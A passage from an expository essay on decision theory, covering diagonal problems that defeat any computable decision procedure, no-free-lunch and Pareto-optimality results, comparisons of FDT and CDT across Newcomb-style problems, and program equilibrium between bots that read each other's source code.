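Games like these are called *diagonal problems*, after the diagonal cells of such a table, which pair each procedure with the problem built from it.

Once *D*'s answer has fixed the winning button in a diagonal problem, anyone who presses that button gets $1. Unlike a prize for following alphabetical decision theory, the payoff doesn't depend on how the player chose.

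More intelligence doesn't help *D*. A clever *D* might work out that it should press whichever button it isn't going to press, but it still has to give an answer, and that answer loses. If we told *D* that the right button pays $1, it would probably press right and get the dollar. But that message is a different text from the description of the diagonal problem, and *D*'s answer to it doesn't affect the prize.

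### What the construction assumes

The construction works only if *D* always gives an answer. If *D* ran forever on the problem, the payment program would wait forever too, and nobody would get anything. The rules can prevent this with a deadline, such as counting no answer within an hour as pressing left. Every run then produces an answer, and the payment program puts the prize under the other button.

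We also have to be able to pose the problem to *D*. Some procedures accept only a finished payoff table, which for this problem would have to show which button wins. The construction doesn't work on them, but only because they can't handle any problem whose rules include running a program, such as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the agent.

Finally, the payment program has to compute *D*'s answer. It needs *D*'s text, any other input *D* uses, such as the time of day, and enough computing power to run *D* to the end. No ordinary program can compute the answer of modal UDT, which consults an oracle about proofs. But an environment with access to the same oracle can, and this is how Fallenstein could construct a losing problem for every modal agent.

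### Procedures that toss coins

Randomizing gives *D* only limited protection. Suppose there are *n* buttons and *D* presses button *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The payment program works out these probabilities and puts a $1 prize under the button *D* is least likely to press, or the lowest-numbered one if several tie. *D* then wins with probability *m*, the smallest of the *pᵢ*. Since each of the *n* probabilities is at least *m*,

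*n* × *m* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ* = 1,

so *m* is at most 1/*n*. For a deterministic procedure, *m* is zero.

With ten buttons, *D* can win at most 10% of the time, which is what TDT's followers get in drnickbone's ten-box game by choosing each box with equal probability. If *D* instead presses button 1 with probability 28% and each of the others with probability 8%, the prize goes under button 2 and *D* wins 8% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a rival who can work out *D*'s probabilities gets $1,000, while *D* averages at most $100.

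This bound assumes that the environment has access to *D*'s exact probabilities. If it can only estimate them, by running *D* many times and counting its choices, it may put the prize under a button that isn't quite the least likely. If every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, that button's probability exceeds the smallest one by at most two points, so *D* wins at most 12% of the time.

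An environment that knows nothing about *D* can't hold it down reliably. If the prize is under button *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and *D* chooses independently of where the prize is, *D* wins with probability

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *pₙqₙ*.

If *D* presses each button with equal probability, it wins with probability 1/*n* wherever the prize is. If the environment hides the prize uniformly at random, every player has the same 1/*n* chance, so the game no longer singles out *D*.

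At the other extreme, an environment that can predict how *D*'s coins will fall can make *D* lose every time. This would be difficult in practice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that besides an artificial agent's source code, an adversary would need the exact state of the machine, which programs use to generate pseudo-random numbers, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream.

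### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against the idea of a universal method for learning from experience. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which tried to define how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains the argument in terms of two conditions that such a method should meet:

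- If the data follow a pattern that some program can generate, the method eventually detects it. From some point on, it gives every correct next observation a probability above 50%.
- A program can carry out the method.

For every computable method that gives a probability for the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. To build the sequence, we compute the method's probability that the next symbol is 1, write 0 if that probability is above 50% and 1 otherwise, and repeat. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. But the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 50%.

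For example, Laplace's rule of succession says that after *k* ones in *t* symbols, the probability of another 1 is (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2). The construction begins like this:

| Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Next symbol | Probability the rule gave that symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The sequence alternates forever, and Laplace's rule never adjusts to the pattern. A better method would detect the alternation, but it would have its own diagonal sequence.

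The losses from these failures add up. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures forecasts by their logarithmic loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the method gave to the symbol that occurred. In base 2, a method loses at least one bit per symbol on its diagonal sequence. A program that generates the sequence predicts it with certainty and loses nothing, so after 1,000 symbols the method is at least 1,000 bits behind.

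Carnap thought the first condition asked for too much. He wanted a method to learn only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a law a method should be able to learn was that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's restriction does block the argument, because if a computable method learns every law of finite span, its diagonal sequence won't obey any such law.

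Putnam believed that scientists meet both conditions by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general framework with a specific method. The framework doesn't say which hypotheses people will propose, or when. If we add a program that supplies them, we get another computable method, which also has a diagonal sequence.

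A method can also escape by giving up the second condition. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a mixture of all computable forecasting methods, each with some positive weight. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of a method with weight *w* by at most −log *w*. If *w* is 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. But no program can compute this mixture, because a computable mixture would have a diagonal sequence of its own.

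### The predictor and the avoider

In a diagonal problem, the environment computes *D*'s choice and makes it the losing one. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives this role to an "avoider", a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. If the predictor's information implies that the avoider will take the train, the avoider works this out and takes the bus. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

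Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, since the avoider can reconstruct it. Reversing the prediction also fails, because the avoider will reconstruct the reversal too and violate the final prediction.

The avoider could also randomize among *n* options, which would leave the predictor a 1/*n* chance of being right. Scriven calculates that reconstructing the prediction is better than randomizing by *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value of surprising the predictor. If a surprise is worth $100, the advantage is $50 with two options and $10 with ten.

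Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, and compared his result to Gödel's theorem. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that he had overlooked how much calculation each side needs. The avoider must calculate enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation, and the predictor must calculate enough to work out what the avoider will do, including that reproduction. Each amount depends on the other, and there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish. The predictor predicts correctly if it alone finishes, but has to guess if only the avoider does.

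Scriven could suppose that the avoider has no time limit. But then the predictor could have none either, and the two might go on calculating forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability", David Lewis and Jane Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider it can't predict. It doesn't follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to show. The diagonal construction has the same limit. For every computable procedure *D* that always answers, there is a problem that *D* loses, but a procedure that always chooses the opposite of *D* wins that problem. The construction also requires enough computing power. A payment program that can run for only a million steps can't carry it out against a procedure that takes two million. That procedure could run the payment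 program first and find out where the prize is.

### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Haim Gaifman devised a paradox that puts rationality in the place of *D*. In the version in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999), Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20. A trustworthy Mr. Z promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Adam reasons perfectly and believes the promise. In one of Gaifman's two senses, a choice is irrational if the person making it believes an alternative is better.

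There are four things that Adam could believe about which choices would earn the bonus:

| Adam believes the bonus comes with | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Irrational choice, which really earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither choice | $10 | $20 | one box |
| one box only | $110 | $20 | both boxes |
| both boxes only | $10 | $120 | one box |
| either choice | $110 | $120 | one box |

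Every belief in the first column is false, because the last column never matches it. The bonus always comes with the choice that Adam would reject given his beliefs, just as a diagonal problem pays for the button that *D* doesn't press. Since Adam reasons perfectly, he notices the mismatch and changes his mind, which puts him in another row where his belief is also false.

Adam might try having no belief about the bonus. Then he doesn't believe that either choice is better, so neither is irrational and neither earns the bonus. But realizing this puts him in the first row. In Gaifman's weaker sense, a choice is also irrational if the agent lacks the belief that it is at least as good as the alternatives. Both choices would then earn the bonus, and realizing this would put Adam in the last row.

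Someone suggested to Gaifman that Adam should toss a coin, since he can't tell which choice is better. But if tossing a coin is rational, it earns no bonus and pays $15 on average. Taking both boxes pays $20, which is better, so the circular reasoning starts again.

The philosopher Robert Koons used a similar example in the *Introduction* (2010) to his book on paradoxes of belief. Columna can take either an empty box or one that contains $100, and Rowena promises her $1,000 if she chooses irrationally. Both reason ideally, and each knows that the other does. With these amounts too, none of the four possible beliefs about the bonus is true.

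Gaifman compares Mr. Z's promise to the sentence "What I am saying now is false", which can't be true or false. He argues that a rational agent can't use the promise in deliberation, so Adam should ignore it, take both boxes and get $20. The promise still has a definite meaning for everyone else. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing two were better, Mr. Z would owe him $100.

Gaifman's companion case, in which Mr. Z offers the $100 for choosing *rationally*, supports this solution. Here the promise causes no paradox, and Adam takes both boxes and gets $120. But the promise still gives him no extra reason to take the second box. If opening that box cost $11, he should leave it, because paying $11 to get $10 would be irrational and would also lose him the bonus.

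Adam's game fails the swap test. Someone who takes one box because they believe it will earn the bonus gets $10, while someone who takes it on a whim gets $110. Losing the bonus is therefore not evidence of how well Adam chooses. A loss in a diagonal problem is harder to excuse this way, since the problem pays $1 to anyone who presses the winning button, whatever their reason.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that Newcomb's problem has a hidden loop of the same sort. He describes it as a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against herself, with the predictor as a mirror, and concludes that no choice is right. But Newcomb's problem doesn't force anyone into false beliefs. A one-boxer can correctly expect to take one box and find it full, and a two-boxer can correctly expect to take both and find box B empty. Adam has no such stable position, because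 his bonus depends on the opposite of what he has reason to do.

### Learning what an option pays when you take it

Oesterheld and colleagues study a version of the diagonal problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a safe option pays $0.50. The risky option pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and nothing otherwise.

Standard decision theory assumes that a rational agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows, including what her own program will do. Suppose the program makes the best choice and doesn't randomize. If she knows it will choose the safe option, the risky one is worth $1 and she should take it instead. If she knows it will choose the risky option, that option is worth nothing and she should take the safe one. Either way, the best choice is one she knows she won't make, so no such agent can exist.

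Their theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids the contradiction by asking how an agent learns over many rounds. It assigns no value to options that she doesn't take. On each round she makes a choice and estimates what she will earn. She also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She has to meet two requirements:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, her estimates are not higher on average than what she earns.
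- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than her own estimate, she must keep testing it by following its recommendation. She may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in these tests fall further and further behind its promises, without limit.

One way to meet these requirements is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small allowances let it bid again later.

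In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises $0.50. The safe option always pays that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, her estimates are at least $0.50, and because she doesn't overestimate, she must earn an average of at least $0.50 per round in the long run. The risky option pays nothing whenever she takes it, so she has to take the safe one in a share of rounds that approaches 100%. She can still test a hypothesis that recommends the risky option. If she does so in 100 of a million rounds, her average is $0.49995.

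By the same standard, an agent who loses a diagonal problem may have made no mistake. Without the safe option, a deterministic agent earns nothing in every round, while an agent who always presses the opposite button earns $1 a round. But every hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff for her turns out to be wrong when she follows it. The theory evaluates an option by what it pays when she takes it, and each button pays her nothing when she presses it.

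Researchers who study repeated choices often ask instead that an agent minimize her *regret*, the gap between what she earned and what the best option would have paid. An agent who always takes the safe option has a regret of $0.50 per round, because the risky option would have paid $1. If she could randomize in a way the environment couldn't predict, she could bring her average regret to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require low regret, partly because an agent can reduce her regret by earning less.

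They show this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more than that. Her average reward is therefore 1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *p*/4, and her regret is *p*²/4:

| | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes option 1 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Always takes option 2 | $0.25 | $0 |

Minimizing regret would cost her $0.50 a round. An agent who meets Oesterheld and colleagues' two requirements learns to take one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, as a follower of EDT would.

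A diagonal argument limits this theory as well. Suppose an agent's list includes every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit, and she can compute her own choices and estimates within the same limit. One hypothesis on her list then computes her choice, recommends a different option and promises the maximum reward. It keeps promising more than her estimate, but she can never test it because she never does what it recommends. So if she often has more than one option and estimates less than the maximum, she can't meet the coverage requirement. An agent who does meet it needs more computing time than the hypotheses on her list, though Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the extra factor can grow as slowly as we like.

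## What follows if every theory loses somewhere

For any decision procedure that a program can carry out, someone can build a diagonal problem in which it loses. It is tempting to infer that no decision theory is better than any other, but there are three different claims here:

- *Every theory loses somewhere.* For each theory, there is a problem in which a rival earns more.
- *No theory beats all its rivals in every problem.*
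- *All theories are equally good.*

If every theory loses somewhere, then no theory beats all its rivals everywhere, but neither claim implies that the theories are equally good. We can see this by comparing FDT and CDT with a silly third theory, whose followers burn $100 and then do whatever CDT recommends. Followers of each theory play Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and drnickbone's first game, in which Omega fills box B if a simulated follower of TDT takes only that box.

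| Theory | Newcomb's problem | drnickbone's first game |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT after burning $100 | $900 | $1,000,900 |

Each of the three theories loses to another in at least one game. But the money-burners end up $100 poorer than ordinary followers of CDT in both games, so the three theories aren't equally good. To show that all theories are equally good, we would also need to show that their gains and losses balance.

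### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that gains and losses do balance for search algorithms. These algorithms look for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function, which gives each of finitely many points one of finitely many values. An algorithm tries one new point at a time and can use the values it has already seen to choose the next point. Let *A* and *B* be any two algorithms, and let *y* be a list of values that an algorithm might see in its first *m* tries. The theorem says that

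the sum over every function *f* of Pr(*y* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = the sum over every function *f* of Pr(*y* | *f*, *m*, *B*).

So if every function counts equally, both algorithms are equally likely to get any given list of values, and any score based on that list has the same average for both. On average, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding a maximum than one that always moves downhill.

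We can check this with three drawers that each hold $10 or nothing. Rosa and Sam may each open two drawers and keep what they find. Rosa opens drawer 1 and then drawer 2. Sam opens drawer 3, then opens drawer 1 if he found money and drawer 2 if he didn't. There are eight ways to fill the drawers:

| Drawers 1, 2 and 3 hold | Rosa finds | Sam finds |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $0, $0 | $0, then $0 | $0, then $0 |
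| $0, $0, $10 | $0, then $0 | $10, then $0 |
| $0, $10, $0 | $0, then $10 | $0, then $10 |
| $0, $10, $10 | $0, then $10 | $10, then $0 |
| $10, $0, $0 | $10, then $0 | $0, then $0 |
| $10, $0, $10 | $10, then $0 | $10, then $10 |
| $10, $10, $0 | $10, then $10 | $0, then $10 |
| $10, $10, $10 | $10, then $10 | $10, then $10 |

Each of the four possible lists appears twice in Rosa's column and twice in Sam's, and Rosa and Sam both average $10. Sam uses what he learns from the first drawer, but this doesn't help him, because whatever he has found so far, an unopened drawer holds $10 in exactly half of the remaining cases.

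The result depends on counting all eight cases equally. If the person filling the drawers always puts $10 in drawer 3, only four cases are left. Sam then averages $15 and Rosa still averages $10.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms have the same average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. For the drawers, this means that if the set includes one way of filling them, it also includes every rearrangement of the same contents. The three cases with $10 in exactly one drawer meet this condition, and both players average $6.67. If we remove the case where the money is in drawer 3, Rosa always finds it and Sam finds it only half the time. Igel and Toussaint say that the sets of functions people meet in practice are unlikely to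 be closed under permutation.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) discuss similar theorems about algorithms that learn from data. They accept that no such algorithm is best in every situation, but reject the common conclusion that all of them are equivalent. That conclusion requires giving every possible situation the same probability, which they argue is unsupported and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

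A form of the theorem still holds when probabilities are unequal. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that if one algorithm does better than another under some probability distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the others. But this comparison treats all distributions alike, so someone who has evidence about which distribution is right needn't worry about it.

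### What a theorem about decision theories would need

Rosa and Sam don't know what is in the drawers, whereas a decision theory normally starts from an accurate description of the problem. Suppose that two buttons each pay $0 or $10, and that the agent knows what each one pays. There are four possible problems. If they count equally, the average payoffs are

- *Press the button that pays more:* ($0 + $10 + $10 + $10) / 4 = $7.50
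- *Always press left:* ($0 + $0 + $10 + $10) / 4 = $5
- *Press the button that pays less:* ($0 + $0 + $0 + $10) / 4 = $2.50

Even with equal weights, some rules are better than others. But if half of the descriptions are false, with the two payoffs swapped, all three rules average $5. A comment on the forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends. It does very well if someone tells agents that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing when the reverse is true.

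The differences also disappear if payments depend on which theory someone follows. Suppose a mind reader pays followers of each of two theories either $0 or $10, whatever they do. If we weight the four possible payment rules equally, followers of each theory average $5.

A no-free-lunch theorem for decision theories would therefore need a definite set of problems, a common scale for their payoffs, and weights under which every theory's gains and losses balance. Diagonal problems show only that each procedure loses something somewhere, not that its gains and losses balance. Because there are infinitely many decision problems, equal positive weights would add up to infinity instead of 1, so an average has to count some problems more than others.

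### Why every policy can be Pareto optimal

A less demanding standard, *Pareto optimality*, does not use averages. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, maximizes expected reward over a weighted mixture of all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal and treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

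Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy meets the standard too, if we count all computable environments. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. Later rewards count for less. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

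Suppose that someone claims a rival policy is at least as good as yours everywhere and better somewhere. The proof answers this in three steps:

1. The two policies must act differently after some history that both can reach, since otherwise they would always earn the same. Take the earliest such history.
2. Build a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history.
3. From that point on, the environment gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the action your policy recommends, and nothing forever if it doesn't.

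Your policy earns more in this environment, so the claim is false. Suppose the first turn's reward counts for 1/2 of the total, the second for 1/4, and so on. If the policies first differ on the third turn, yours scores 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 more. The environment is computable even if your policy isn't, because the environment's program has to store only one finite history and one action. The 2015 proof covered deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result for all policies.

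A policy of never doing anything is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is a policy of always pressing a button that gives electric shocks. We can't use a standard that every policy meets to identify good policies. Excluding unfair problems doesn't help, because the buddy environment rewards an action no matter who takes it and so passes the swap test.

The result depends on the agents not knowing which environment they are in. Suppose instead that two decision procedures each start from a description of the problem. They act the same in every problem except a choice between $1 and $100, where one takes the $1 and the other takes the $100. If payoffs depend only on the agent's policy in the problem at hand, the second procedure earns $99 more in that choice and the same everywhere else. So Pareto optimality can still exclude some bad procedures of this kind. But we can't use it to choose between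 FDT and CDT, since each earns more than the other in at least one problem.

### Three ways to rank theories

There are at least three ways to rank theories that each lose somewhere. We can restrict the class of problems, weight problems by their probability, or look for the theory whose worst shortfall is smallest. To compare these methods, we need a problem in which FDT loses badly.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a decision problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The player faces the usual two boxes, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player *would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem*. Everyone should take both boxes here. Agents who do so get $1,000 if they would take one box in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 if they would take both.

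The table assumes perfect predictors, and followers of FDT who consider each problem separately.

| Problem | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| drnickbone's first game | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |

**Restricting the class.** Newcomb's Revenge fails the swap test if a policy covers only the problem at hand. If we exclude it and count the other two problems equally, FDT leads by $499,000 on average. This assumes we have a good reason to give Newcomb's Revenge no weight, rather than just less. We also still have to choose weights for the two remaining problems, because each theory wins one of them. CDT would come out ahead if nearly all the weight were on drnickbone's game.

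**Weighting by probability.** If the three problems have probabilities *p*, *b* and *r*, in the order of the table, FDT's average lead is

$999,000 × *p* − $1,000 × *b* − $1,000,000 × *r*.

With equal probabilities, CDT is ahead by $667. If Newcomb's problem has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, FDT is ahead by $399,200. If Newcomb's Revenge has the 60% probability instead, CDT is ahead by $400,400. This approach assumes we can estimate the probabilities and that a dollar is worth the same in every problem. Doubling the money at stake in a problem has the same effect on the comparison as doubling its weight.

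Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights. They examine a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. A program's length, and so the weight, depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some language gives it almost the highest possible score. A version of AIXI designed for one language can score close to zero when another language sets the weights.

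Some choices of weights may still be more reasonable than others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues for weights that favour simpler functions and proves that some search algorithms then do better than others, although the advantage is limited. We may also have evidence about which decision problems people face.

**Minimizing the worst shortfall** favours CDT by a small margin. A theory's shortfall in a problem is how much less it earns than the best theory under comparison. FDT's worst shortfall is $1,000,000, in Newcomb's Revenge, and CDT's is $999,000, in Newcomb's problem. If we give Newcomb's Revenge no weight, FDT's worst shortfall falls to $1,000, and the method favours FDT. It also favours FDT if we keep Newcomb's Revenge but reduce the demon's prize to $900,000.

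Two theories with the same average can still differ in how far each falls behind the other on a single problem, as Wolpert and Macready noted for search algorithms. Suppose one theory earns $1 less than its rival in each of ten problems and $10 more in an eleventh. They earn the same in total, but the first never falls more than $1 behind, while its rival falls $10 behind once.

We don't need probabilities to find the worst shortfall, except to decide which problems are possible at all. But a one-in-a-billion problem can then determine the ranking. The method also assumes a limit on the stakes. If the stakes of every problem could be multiplied without limit, any theory that lost one problem would have an unlimited shortfall.

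### Wei Dai's trade-off

Wei Dai prefers to weight problems by how likely they are. In a forum discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which an agent loses by working out her predictor's forecast, he asked why anyone would define "fair" problems to exclude it. He suspected the definition might just be a way to justify not solving the problem. He suggested looking instead for the theory that makes the best trade-off across the problems that we, or the agents we build, can expect to face.

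The other person in the discussion doubted that any theory could win there without doing worse elsewhere. Dai replied that a combined theory could do this by first identifying the kind of problem and then using whichever theory does best on it.

We can test this on the three problems above. Suppose a combined theory follows FDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the other two. It earns $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 in drnickbone's game, as much as the better theory in each case. But in Newcomb's Revenge it earns only $1,000, because the demon predicts that it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Switching theories can't get it the million in both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, because the two predictors reward opposite choices in Newcomb's problem.

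So Dai's argument works when an agent's choices in one kind of problem don't affect her payoffs in another. When they do, she may have to accept a loss somewhere. Patrick LaVictoire's pair of prizes involves the same kind of trade-off, since no modal agent can win both. The combined theory would also lose to its rivals in a version of drnickbone's game built around it.

Dai's opponent still thought classes of fair problems were useful, because studying one class had led to CDT and studying another had led to TDT. This is a reasonable defence of fairness as a research tool, and it is compatible with Dai's view about which theory to use.

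### Do discriminatory problems cancel out?

In 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that FDT doesn't always earn the most. One example was much like the mind reader who pays would-be two-boxers. Bentham's Bulldog accepted that this may seem unfair, but said that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply on LessWrong, limits the comparison to problems in which agents know what simulations there are and predictors see only what the agents do. It excludes Newcomb's Revenge on the grounds that FDT loses there only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. It argues that ignoring the excluded problems does no harm, because each has a mirror image that favours the other theory. The mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge is "Newcomb's Apology", which pays the million to people who would take one box in Newcomb's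 problem. The mirror image of a prize for following CDT is a prize for following FDT.

| Problem | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

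If the two problems in each pair have equal weights, their leads cancel and only FDT's $999,000 lead in Newcomb's problem is left. The arithmetic is correct, but the post doesn't give a good reason for the equal weights. We can always imagine a mirror image of a problem, but we can't infer from this how often we will meet it. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a weight of 10%, Newcomb's Revenge 30%, Newcomb's Apology 15%, and the two prizes 22.5% each. FDT's average lead is then $99,900 − $150,000 = −$50,100.

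Schwarz doubted that anyone knows whether Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge is more common. A commenter on his post answered that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which is a bit like Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a better argument for FDT than the one from symmetry, because it concerns how often the problems arise. Another commenter wondered whether problems like Newcomb's are that common, since people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another.

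Swapping the theories in a game doesn't always reverse the result. In drnickbone's first game, Omega simulates a follower of FDT, and FDT's followers earn $1,000 less than CDT's. If Omega simulates a follower of CDT instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty. Everyone then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. FDT loses the original game but only ties in the swapped one, so the two results don't cancel out. Putting more money in box A would increase FDT's loss in the original game. A rule against looking at the player's theory doesn't exclude either game.

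Weights can also change what FDT recommends. A comment on the reply describes two problems, "Mini Newcomb", with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and "Bloody Revenge", with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. The payoff in Bloody Revenge depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb, so an agent who seems to be in Mini Newcomb might be a simulation that determines the billion-dollar prize. Taking one box gains $999 in Mini Newcomb but costs $1 billion in Bloody Revenge, so one-boxing is better only if Bloody Revenge is less than about a millionth as likely as Mini Newcomb. According to the comment, FDT can't give an answer to Mini Newcomb until we specify which other problems are possible and how likely they are.

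The same reasoning applies to the three-problem comparison. If Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge are equally likely, a follower of FDT who knows this should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She gives up $999,000 there but gains $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. She then earns as much as a follower of CDT in each problem.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think averages can settle which theory is right. On this view, one wrong answer is enough to refute a theory of rational choice, but a theory can do badly without giving a wrong answer. By that standard, Newcomb's Revenge is no evidence against FDT, which correctly recommends taking both boxes there. MacAskill's Bomb would refute FDT if taking the left box is wrong, however rarely anyone would see the bomb.

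## AI agents whose code and weights can be inspected

Several of the games so far contain a copy of the agent or a program that predicts her choice. Unlike a person, a computer program can be copied, and its owner can publish the code. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, imagines a charity that lets an AI system manage its donations and publishes the system's source code. Other people's programs could then respond to the system's code as well as its choices.

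Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). The payoffs for one player are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $4 | $1 |

In the *program game*, each player submits a program that chooses for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Programs can use each other's code in at least three ways.

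### Comparing program text

The simplest program that sustains cooperation, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit CliqueBot get $3 each. If one of them submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

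The arrangement fails if the texts differ at all, and both players then get $1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough. An extra space would also be enough, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". People who write their programs independently would therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

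The game against CliqueBot fails the swap test. Suppose one player submits CliqueBot itself, and another submits a program that contains a quotation of CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with programs that match it. These two programs respond in the same way to every opponent. But CliqueBot cooperates only with the first, which gets $3, while the second cooperates and gets nothing. (The two ordinary rewrites above don't show this as cleanly. Each looks for its own text, so they would cooperate with different programs and don't have the same policy.)

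Text comparison can also enforce unequal bargains. One program could cooperate 60% of the time and the other all the time. Each would defect if the other's text differed from the expected text. The players would average $3.40 and $1.80 respectively. The second player might resent this, but any other program would earn her at most $1.

### Proving what the other program will do

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no program can take advantage of it. Barasz and colleagues' version searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic (PA).

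Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, but Löb's theorem, which kept modal UDT off the Troll Bridge, shows that both proofs exist:

1. If PA proves that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will cooperate, and the same holds with the roles reversed.
2. So if PA proves that both cooperate, both cooperate.
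3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore has its proof, and each player gets $3.

The outcome depends on which kind of proof the programs look for. By the same reasoning, two programs that defect if they can prove the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect and get $1.

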